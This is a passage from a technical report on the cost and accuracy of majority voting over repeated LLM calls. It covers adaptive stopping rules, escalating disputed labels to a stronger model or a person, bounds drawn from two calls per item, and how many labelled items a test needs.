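| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.55 | 90.4% | 4.58 | 88.6% |

For two of the models, the method stopped after one sample, without voting. This saved over 80% of the calls and lost less than a point of accuracy, mainly because voting added little on this test. At 99% certainty, the method did vote, and it used 23 to 32% fewer samples than Adaptive-Consistency, with accuracy between 0.7 points lower and 0.5 points higher.

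Best-of-∞ does not need past data. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, measure how strongly the answers so far support the claim that the current leader is the model's most common answer. If P is the probability that this is true and s is the number of different answers seen, the program stops when

s × P / (1 − P)

passes a chosen threshold. On MATH-500, a mathematics test with open answers, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of 10, and about 10 matched a fixed vote of 100. The saving in tokens was smaller, because the program stopped soonest on easy problems, where each response was already short.

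A program can also stop sooner if it reads the model's probabilities for all the options at the end of each response, instead of only the option chosen. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 46 to 96% fewer samples than adaptive rules that only count answers, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux. The saving depends on how undecided the model still is when it reaches the answer. Suppose its two most common options have average probabilities of 40% and 30%. If every response ends with those same probabilities, the program needs about one-thirteenth as many samples to reach a very high level of certainty. If every response ends fully committed to one option, the method saves nothing. Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B was almost completely committed by that point, so the method would probably save little with that model.

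Li and Li tested how often approximate rules change the result of a 16-sample vote. They timed each rule on 32 MMLU-Pro questions, making one call at a time, and counted changed answers on a separate set of 1,200.

| Rule | Time saved, Qwen3.5-2B | Answers changed, Qwen3.5-2B | Answers changed, Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy change in points, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when certain | 26% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
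| Adaptive-Consistency, 95% | 38% | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Early stopping, groups of four | 25% | 1 | 6 | −0.08 |
| Bayesian stopping, 95% | 46% | 11 | 22 | −0.75 |

Adaptive-Consistency looks like the best compromise, since it changed one answer in 1,200. Bayesian stopping saved the most time, but it lowered the 4B model's accuracy by more than chance would usually produce. It also needed 256 extra calls beforehand to estimate how the model usually answers. With those calls included, it took longer than the full vote for the 2B model on the 32 timed questions, though a larger job would spread the calls over more items.

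### Sharing one budget across a dataset

The rules so far treat each item separately, so the total cost is unknown until the job ends. Feng and colleagues propose Blend-ASC, which starts with a fixed number of calls for the whole dataset and gives more of them to items whose answers are still uncertain.

They show that the chance of a vote missing the model's most common answer shrinks at a rate that depends on

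(√p₁ − √p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. This is 0.083 for a question split 70% to 30%, and 0.0056 for one with top answers at 50% and 40%. The second question needs about 15 times as many samples to reach the same level of certainty, so giving both the same number is wasteful.

Blend-ASC ranks the questions by how uncertain their leading answers are, makes one more call for the most uncertain one, and repeats until the budget runs out. It combines two rankings. The ranking from Adaptive-Consistency counts for more at the start, when there are few samples, and a more cautious one counts for more towards the end. A question that has already had more than 16 times the average number of samples gets no more, because some near-ties would otherwise use up the budget. The method needs all the items at the start, so it suits an archive of reviews better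 than messages that arrive throughout the day.

Across two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, Blend-ASC matched a 64-sample vote with 6.8 times fewer samples on average at a temperature of 0.8. At 1.0, where answers vary more, it used 3.1 times fewer. On GPQA Diamond, the only test of the three with fixed options, Qwen2.5-32B needed 8 samples at 0.8 and 21 at 1.0. All these figures exclude questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and a user cannot identify those questions in advance.

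### The vote behind each saving

Some of the largest reported savings come from comparisons with very large votes. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have the model answer each task twice, once by reasoning in words and once by writing a program that a computer runs. Agreement between the two answers settled 78.6% of tasks, and the total number of samples fell by a factor of 9.3. Since the remaining tasks needed at least three samples each, the comparison must have been with a vote of about 20 samples or more.

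In a vote of three ordinary samples, the first two usually agree, which settles the result. The new claim is that agreement between two kinds of reasoning can replace a much larger vote. This is plausible if the two kinds make different mistakes. But one of them relies on a program, and few everyday labelling tasks suit that approach, because calculation can't settle questions such as whether a message is a complaint.

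The table compares the savings. The figures for Adaptive-Consistency and early stopping come from Li and Li, who replayed stored answers to mathematics problems from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. The model was nearly always consistent on these problems.

| Method | Compared with | Saving in samples | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when certain | 3 votes | 29% | 1,000-item example |
| Stop when certain | 5 votes | 35% | 1,000-item example |
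| Stop when certain | 16 votes | 28% | MMLU-Pro, small models |
| Adaptive-Consistency, 95% | 32 votes | 84.5% | MATH-500 |
| Early stopping, groups of eight | 32 votes | 70% | MATH-500 |
| Best-of-∞ | 10 votes | About 70% | MATH-500 |
| Best-of-∞ | 100 votes | About 90% | MATH-500 |
| Blend-ASC | 64 votes | 6.8 times fewer | Mathematics and GPQA Diamond, favourable questions only |
| Bayesian stopping, 99% | Adaptive-Consistency (8 to 12 samples) | 23 to 32% | CommonsenseQA |
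| Reading option probabilities | Adaptive rules that count answers | 46 to 96% | MMLU-Redux |
| Words and a program | About 20 votes or more | 9.3 times fewer | Reasoning tasks |

Savings measured against 32 or 64 votes do not carry over to a budget of three. Replacing 40 calls with five saves 87.5%, but five calls are still more than three. A rule that always returns the same result as three votes can at most skip the third call, saving a third of the calls. Stopping when the first two samples agree already saves nearly that much on easy data.

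### Skipping the vote

When voting uses three calls per item, a program can save more than a third of them only by accepting some answers after a single call. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes ReASC, which does this when the model's confidence in its first answer is high enough. Otherwise, ReASC keeps sampling and gives extra weight to confident answers, as *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes. With Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, ReASC cut computation by about 70% compared with ordinary voting. Confidence may be a poorer guide on other tasks, as it was in Bahuguna's tests on hard science questions.

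Yang and colleagues, who counted the right answers that voting turned wrong in very small models, also designed a rule for skipping the vote. The program gets one greedy answer and calculates a score from it. The simplest score uses the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. Another uses 12 measurements, including the length of the answer and the number of digits and commas in the question, to estimate the chance that a vote would correct a wrong answer. If the score is below a threshold, the program keeps the greedy answer. Otherwise it takes a five-sample vote.

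The best version of the rule used 36 to 79% less computing than voting on every question and kept about 98% of the accuracy. The table gives each model's results on 400 mathematics problems. Never voting removes 80% of the computing, and the last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how much of the voting accuracy remains.

| Model | Votes skipped | Computing removed | Voting accuracy kept (95% interval) | Kept by never voting |
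|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 86.0% | 69% | 98.1% (82.5 to 112.5) | 95.0% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 99.3% | 79% | 98.7% (76.5 to 120.6) | 97.1% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 44.7% | 36% | 98.8% (86.2 to 112.4) | 82.8% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 57.9% | 46% | 98.5% (77.9 to 122.0) | 84.7% |

The rule would probably do somewhat worse than the 98% figure on new problems, because the researchers chose each threshold to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy, and then measured the result on the same problems. The figure is also imprecise. The lower ends of the confidence intervals are between 76% and 86%, because the models solved so few problems that a handful of answers makes a large difference.

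For the Qwen models, the rule was barely better than never voting. With the 4-bit version, the difference was about one problem in 400. The rule was more useful for Gemma, which gained more from voting, but it also skipped far fewer votes there.

The savings also depend on counting the greedy answer as one of the five votes. If the program has to draw five new samples, the rule removes 25 to 79% of the computing. With a budget of three, being unable to count the first answer would matter more, because each disputed item would need four calls instead of three.

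### Sending disputed items to another model or a person

Stopping rules find the model's most common answer with fewer calls, but that answer may be wrong. In the CommonsenseQA test, Adaptive-Consistency with a 99% threshold found the most common answer to every question for all three models, but 10 to 14% of those answers were incorrect. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to an item, the program stops early, just as it does on an easy item.

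More samples from the same model would not help with such items, but a different source of answers might. On CommonsenseQA, the most common answer was correct for 87.6% of the questions, and the correct answer was among the top two for 93.3%. The correct answer therefore came second on 5.7% of the questions, and a better judge could have picked it from the samples.

Escalation limits the extra calls by sending an item elsewhere only when its samples disagree. A method called ModelSwitch sends it to another model. Suppose a program makes two calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 for each item in the 1,000-item example, and one call to Claude Sonnet 5.5 for each of the 115 items on which the two answers differ. At the earlier prices of $0.0001 and $0.002 a call, this costs $0.43. A third Haiku call would be right on 63% of the disputed items. If Sonnet were right on 80% instead, accuracy would rise from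 89.9% to 91.9%, and each extra correct label would cost about one cent.

Escalation can't correct the 58 items on which both Haiku calls give the same wrong label, so accuracy can't exceed 94.2%, however good the second model is. If Sonnet scored 95% on the whole dataset, sending it every item would cost $2.00 and get 31 more labels right than escalation, at an extra cost of about $0.05 per additional correct label.

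A person can also check the disputed items. If a call costs $0.002, a human check costs $0.17 and the person makes no mistakes, making two calls per item and checking the 115 disagreements costs about $23 and reaches the full 94.2% accuracy. Making all three calls and checking every item on which they don't all agree costs about $35 and reaches 96.3%. The third call is useful even when the first two agree, because it reveals 58 more doubtful items, and each additional error corrected costs about $0.54.

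## How can a small labelled test show whether voting will pay?

You can set bounds on how much voting could raise or lower accuracy by sampling two answers for each labelled item. If you sample a third, you can measure the gain from three votes directly. A gain of one or two percentage points is still hard to distinguish from chance, so the number of items and the method of comparison matter as much as the number of answers per item.

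### What two answers per item reveal

For tasks with two labels, Liu's two-call method runs the model twice on each labelled item and counts how often both answers are right, exactly one is right, or both are wrong. In the 1,000-item example, the expected counts are about 826, 115 and 58. These imply a single-call accuracy of 88.4% (82.6% plus half of 11.5%) and a correlation between two calls of ρ = 0.44.

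A third call can change the result only on the 115 items where the first two answers disagree. One of those answers is right and the other wrong, so a single call is right half the time on these items. The third call casts the deciding vote. If it is right with probability t on the disputed items, then

gain from three votes = disagreement rate × (t − 1/2)

Since t lies between 0 and 1, three votes can't raise or lower accuracy by more than half the disagreement rate, or 5.8 points in the example. A user can estimate this limit by running unlabelled texts twice and halving the share whose two answers differ.

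Correct labels narrow the range. Let b be the chance that the second answer is right when the first is wrong, and a the chance that it is right when the first is right. In the example these are 49.7% and 93.5%, and t must lie between them. Items that have produced one wrong and one right answer are easier on average than items known only to have produced a wrong one, so t is at least b. They are also harder on average than items known only to have produced a right answer, so t is at most a. Liu's three-vote bounds are equivalent to

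disagreement rate × (b − 1/2) ≤ gain ≤ disagreement rate × (a − 1/2)

For the example, they run from −0.03 to +5.0 points. The true gain is 1.5, because t is 63%.

Voting is certain to help if b is above one half, meaning that a wrong first answer is followed by a right answer more often than by another wrong one. For this to hold, pairs with exactly one right answer must be more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong, because only half of these mixed pairs begin with the wrong answer. In the example, 11.5% of pairs are mixed, just short of the required 11.7%.

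The bounds can't be tighter without more information, because different datasets can produce the same pair counts as the example. In one, the model always answers 77% of items correctly and the rest have q = 0.497, so voting would slightly lower accuracy. In another, the model always answers 5% of items wrongly and the rest have q = 0.935, so voting would raise accuracy by five points.

The range widens as votes are added. The cap is about 3% larger for five votes than for three, and for unlimited votes it equals the full disagreement rate. In the example, unlimited votes could give any accuracy from 76.9% to 99.9%, although the true figure is 90.0%. For numbers of votes in between, Liu proves that the best and worst cases can always be built from at most three different values of q, so a computer can find them.

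Parts of the method also work with more than two labels. If two answers match, a third can't change the vote, so the cap of half the disagreement rate holds as long as the program breaks ties at random. The lower bound also holds, because a correct label with a majority always wins, but the upper bound can fail because the correct label may win with only a plurality.

The cap is most useful for ruling voting out. The company that tags product reviews needed a gain of 8 points to break even on three calls per item, so voting can't pay with the gain capped at 5.8 points. If the company made the third call only after a disagreement, it would break even at about 4.5 points, which is just below the upper bound of 5.0, and two calls would no longer be enough to tell whether voting pays. For the misdirected messages, a gain of 0.07 points is enough to break even, and both a profit and a small loss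 are possible within the bounds.

### Three models on two yes/no tasks

Liu tried the method on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small models answered yes or no to 8,192 items per task, five times at each of three temperatures (0.2, 1 and 2). The table gives the accuracy of one call and the gain from five votes at the same temperature.

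| Task and model | One call, T = 0.2 | One call, T = 1 | Gain, T = 1 | One call, T = 2 | Gain, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B | 80.7% | 78.1% | +2.03 | 75.5% | +2.47 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 83.0% | 81.5% | +1.21 | 80.2% | +1.98 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 84.1% | +0.17 | 83.9% | +0.14 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 65.3% | 62.2% | +1.92 | 60.2% | +2.57 |
| QQP, Phi-4-mini | 70.6% | 70.6% | −0.02 | 71.0% | +0.32 |
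| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 81.2% | −0.01 | 80.9% | +0.04 |

At a temperature of 0.2, no gain or loss from voting exceeded 0.1 points. Qwen had the highest single-call accuracy on both tasks and never gained more than 0.17 points from five votes. On QNLI at 0.2, its first two answers disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 items, so three votes could gain at most 0.46 points, even after allowing for sampling error and for the choice among 18 settings.

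The two-call bounds were less informative for Llama. On QNLI at a temperature of 1, voting over three answers raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but the bounds on three-vote accuracy ran from 74.6% to 85.2% with sampling error included. Single-call accuracy was 78.1%, so the test could not show whether voting would raise or lower accuracy.

Liu also used development data to choose two settings in advance, then tested each on 6,144 fresh draws. Both settings used a temperature of 2. In one, Llama judged longer QQP pairs. In the other, Phi answered QNLI questions, and a program picked the wording at random from eight versions on each call.

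| Setting | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Guaranteed gain, 95% confidence | Measured gain from three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, longer QQP pairs | 2,310 | 966 | At least 0.70 | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.8) |
| Phi, QNLI with varied wording | 1,770 | 709 | At least 0.72 | 4.7 (3.4 to 5.9) |

Mixed pairs were more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers in both settings, and a third call on 1,024 of the draws confirmed the gains. The method therefore worked in both settings, but they are unlike most real systems. Many current models no longer let users set the temperature, and AWS's *Request and Response* lists 1 as the maximum for Claude.

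High temperature also caused much of the error that voting removed. On the same 1,024 QNLI draws, Phi scored 84.3% with one call to a plain prompt, compared with 81.2% for three votes with varied wording. In the larger grid, five votes at a temperature of 2 did worse than one call at 0.2 for Llama on both tasks and for Phi on QNLI. Five votes at a temperature of 1 did no better than one call at 0.2. The gains from voting at 1 therefore matter mainly to users whose service offers no lower temperature.

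The same caution applies to a change in rank that Liu reports. On QNLI, Phi at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at 0.2 with one call each, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes each. Users should therefore compare models at the number of votes they plan to use. However, a single call to Phi at 0.2 was more accurate than either of these setups, even when they used five votes.

### Adding a third call

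If the choice is between one call and three, there is little reason to stop at the bounds that two calls give. With two labels, a third call is needed only where the first two disagree, so measuring the three-vote result in the example takes 2,115 calls, compared with 2,000 for the bounds.

The bounds save more when the user is considering larger votes. In the paper on accuracy curves that change direction, Liu proves that three labelled calls per item are enough to estimate three-vote accuracy, and five are enough for both three-vote and five-vote accuracy. Testing more items makes those estimates more precise, but in general it can't determine the accuracy of a vote larger than the number of calls per item.

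The user can forecast the results of voting by accepting an assumption about how difficulty varies. Liu assumed a bell curve and fitted it to the two-call counts. Across the 18 settings, the forecasts for three and five votes were off by about 0.2 points on average and were usually too optimistic. They are accurate enough to distinguish Llama from Qwen, but not to support a decision that depends on a gain of a few tenths of a point.

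All of these methods require a new answer on each call. If a system returns a stored response when a prompt is repeated, the first two answers always match and voting appears useless. Prompt caching does not have this effect.

### A test plan

1. Draw items at random from the texts the system will handle, leave out any that helped in writing the prompt, and have people label them.
2. Run the single call the system would otherwise make on every item, greedily if the service allows it.
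3. On the same items, collect at least three samples at the settings planned for voting.
4. Store the label from every response, including invalid ones, along with the response itself.
5. Compare the vote with both baselines, the greedy call and one random sample. Count the answers that voting turns from wrong to right and from right to wrong, separately for each label if some errors cost more than others.
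6. Check whether the difference could be luck, then apply the break-even rule to the whole plausible range of gains.

Using the same items for every method removes the luck of drawing an easier or harder set. It also allows McNemar's test, which looks only at the items where two methods differ:

z = (corrected − spoiled) / √(corrected + spoiled)

If voting were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, z would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time, which is why the earlier rule uses twice the square root. In the 1,000-item example, a separate vote over three new samples corrects about 55 answers and spoils about 40, so z is 1.5. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about one time in eight. The gain is real, but a typical test of 1,000 items would not establish it.

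Statistical software offers several versions of the test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the "exact" version and the one with a "continuity correction" because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the formula above or the "mid-p" version, which takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. With 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.053, which is above the usual 0.05 limit, and the mid-p value is 0.035, which is below it.

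A very small labelled test can't produce a significant result unless the effect is large. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that the exact test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, which on 50 items is a gain of 12 percentage points.

### How many labelled items are enough?

The number depends on the gain g and on the share of answers that change, d. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for paired tests, which can be written as

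items needed = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the test would detect a real gain of size g four times out of five. If voting changes 5% of the answers and raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, the test needs about 1,740 items.

| Gain | 2% of answers change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6,270 | 15,690 | 31,390 |
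| 1 point | 1,560 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 1.5 points | 690 | 1,740 | 3,480 |
| 3 points | Impossible | 430 | 860 |

(The gain can't be larger than the share of answers that change.)

When Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size from three real comparisons between models, the test found the difference in 80 to 83% of trials. Kotawala also warns that a common way of adapting the output of sample-size calculators designed for two separate groups gives only half the number of items needed for paired data.

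Similar test items provide less information than independent ones. In one comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621 once Kotawala accounted for the difference between the models being concentrated in a few subjects. A shop whose test messages mostly concern one delayed shipment would have the same problem.

These numbers also show that a small test can easily miss a real gain. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, makes this point about 200-item tests. If 5% of answers change, such a test can reliably detect only gains of about 4.4 points or more, so finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a gain of one or two points.

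### Getting more from each labelled item

Much of the noise in a simple comparison comes from single calls being right or wrong by chance on some items. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging lowered the smallest detectable difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

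The same idea works for voting. If a test collects three samples per item, the single-call baseline can be their average accuracy rather than one sample's accuracy. If two of the three are right, the item scores 1 for the vote and 2/3 for the single call, a difference of +1/3. With one right, the difference is −1/3, and with none or three it is zero. Liu used this method to measure the gains in the two held-out settings. McNemar's test doesn't apply to fractions, so the user divides the average difference by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be luck.

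With more than three samples per item, the user can average over every possible vote of three. Suppose a two-label item has five stored answers, three of them right. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and the right answer has a majority in seven. The item scores 70% for a three-sample vote and 60% for a single call. To compare the vote with a greedy call instead, the user replaces the 60% with 100% if the greedy answer was right and 0% if it was wrong.

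This table shows how many labelled items it would take to detect the 1.5-point gain in the 1,000-item example, again with 80% power.

| How the test compares three votes with one random sample | Labelled items | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| A separate single call and three new samples | 3,250 | 13,000 |
| The first of the three samples is the single call | 1,990 | 5,970 |
| The average of the three samples is the single call | 660 | 1,980 |
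| Average over all votes of three from five samples | 234 | 1,170 |
| Average over all votes of three from ten samples | 117 | 1,170 |

The first method needs almost 14 times as many labelled items as the fourth. The smallest figures are the least reliable, because a sample of 117 would contain only about a dozen items from each of the two hard groups.

### Why the logs need every answer

With two labels, a record of which answers were right, wrong or invalid is enough to calculate the accuracy of any vote. With more labels, the accuracy also depends on whether the wrong answers match. In the earlier example of 20 stored answers, the same record fitted a voting accuracy of 20.5% if the wrong answers matched and 97.8% if they differed.

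Gui and colleagues measured how much this matters on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options. For a vote of nine, the correctness records of four model setups could only narrow the possible accuracy to a range 16 to 33 points wide. Also recording the numbers of invalid responses and answer options reduced the width to between 8 and 14 points. That was still far too wide to show whether 17 votes were better than nine, since the actual gains from the extra votes were 0.2 to 0.6 points.

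A log that keeps the count for each label gives one exact figure for the accuracy of a smaller vote. Going through every subset can be slow, since there are 167,960 ways to choose nine answers out of 20, but Gui and colleagues found a shortcut called Plurality-U. For each possible number of right answers in the vote, it goes through the wrong labels one at a time and counts the combinations in which none of them gets more votes than the right label, with partial credit for ties. In 14 of 15 timing tests, this was faster than estimating the result from 2,000 random subsets.

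The calculation has to treat invalid responses the same way the real system will. In one group of older datasets, where 23% of responses were invalid, counting them as votes for the same wrong answer instead of as missing votes changed the measured accuracy by up to 49 points. Where invalid responses were rare, the choice changed it by at most 0.3 points.

You can also test voting on stored answers at no extra cost. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reused twelve responses per question from a study of legal documents. With a fixed prompt, voting over three responses changed the accuracy of four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. The paper concludes that the data don't establish a benefit from voting. The comparison used only 30 questions, so the data don't rule out a one-point gain either.

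### New items or more repeats?

The best way to divide a fixed number of calls between new items and repeats depends on what the test is meant to measure. For measuring the accuracy of a single call, new items are usually more useful than repeats. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variation in scores to differences between items, so repeating the same questions adds little information.

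For the model's consistency, repeats matter much more. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers how often a two-label answer differs from the model's own most common answer to the same item. With B calls in total, the formula recommends

items = √(πB/8) and repeats per item = √(8B/π)

For 3,000 calls, Nowak's formula gives about 34 items with 87 repeats each. The repeats are necessary because a model looks more consistent than it is when each item is sampled only a few times. But the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are correct, and 34 items would be far too few to measure accuracy.

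The gain from voting lies between these two cases because it depends on both how the items differ and how much the answers vary. In the 1,000-item example, taking five or ten samples per item takes the same total number of calls, far fewer than taking three samples per item.

Because labels cost more than calls, it is cheaper to sample each item more times and label fewer items. If a person's label costs $0.17 per item and a call costs $0.002, the test costs about $116 with three samples per item, of which $112 is for labels. With five samples per item, it costs about $42. A user who already has thousands of labelled items has less reason to limit how many they use, and a larger test set is less likely to contain too few hard items by chance.
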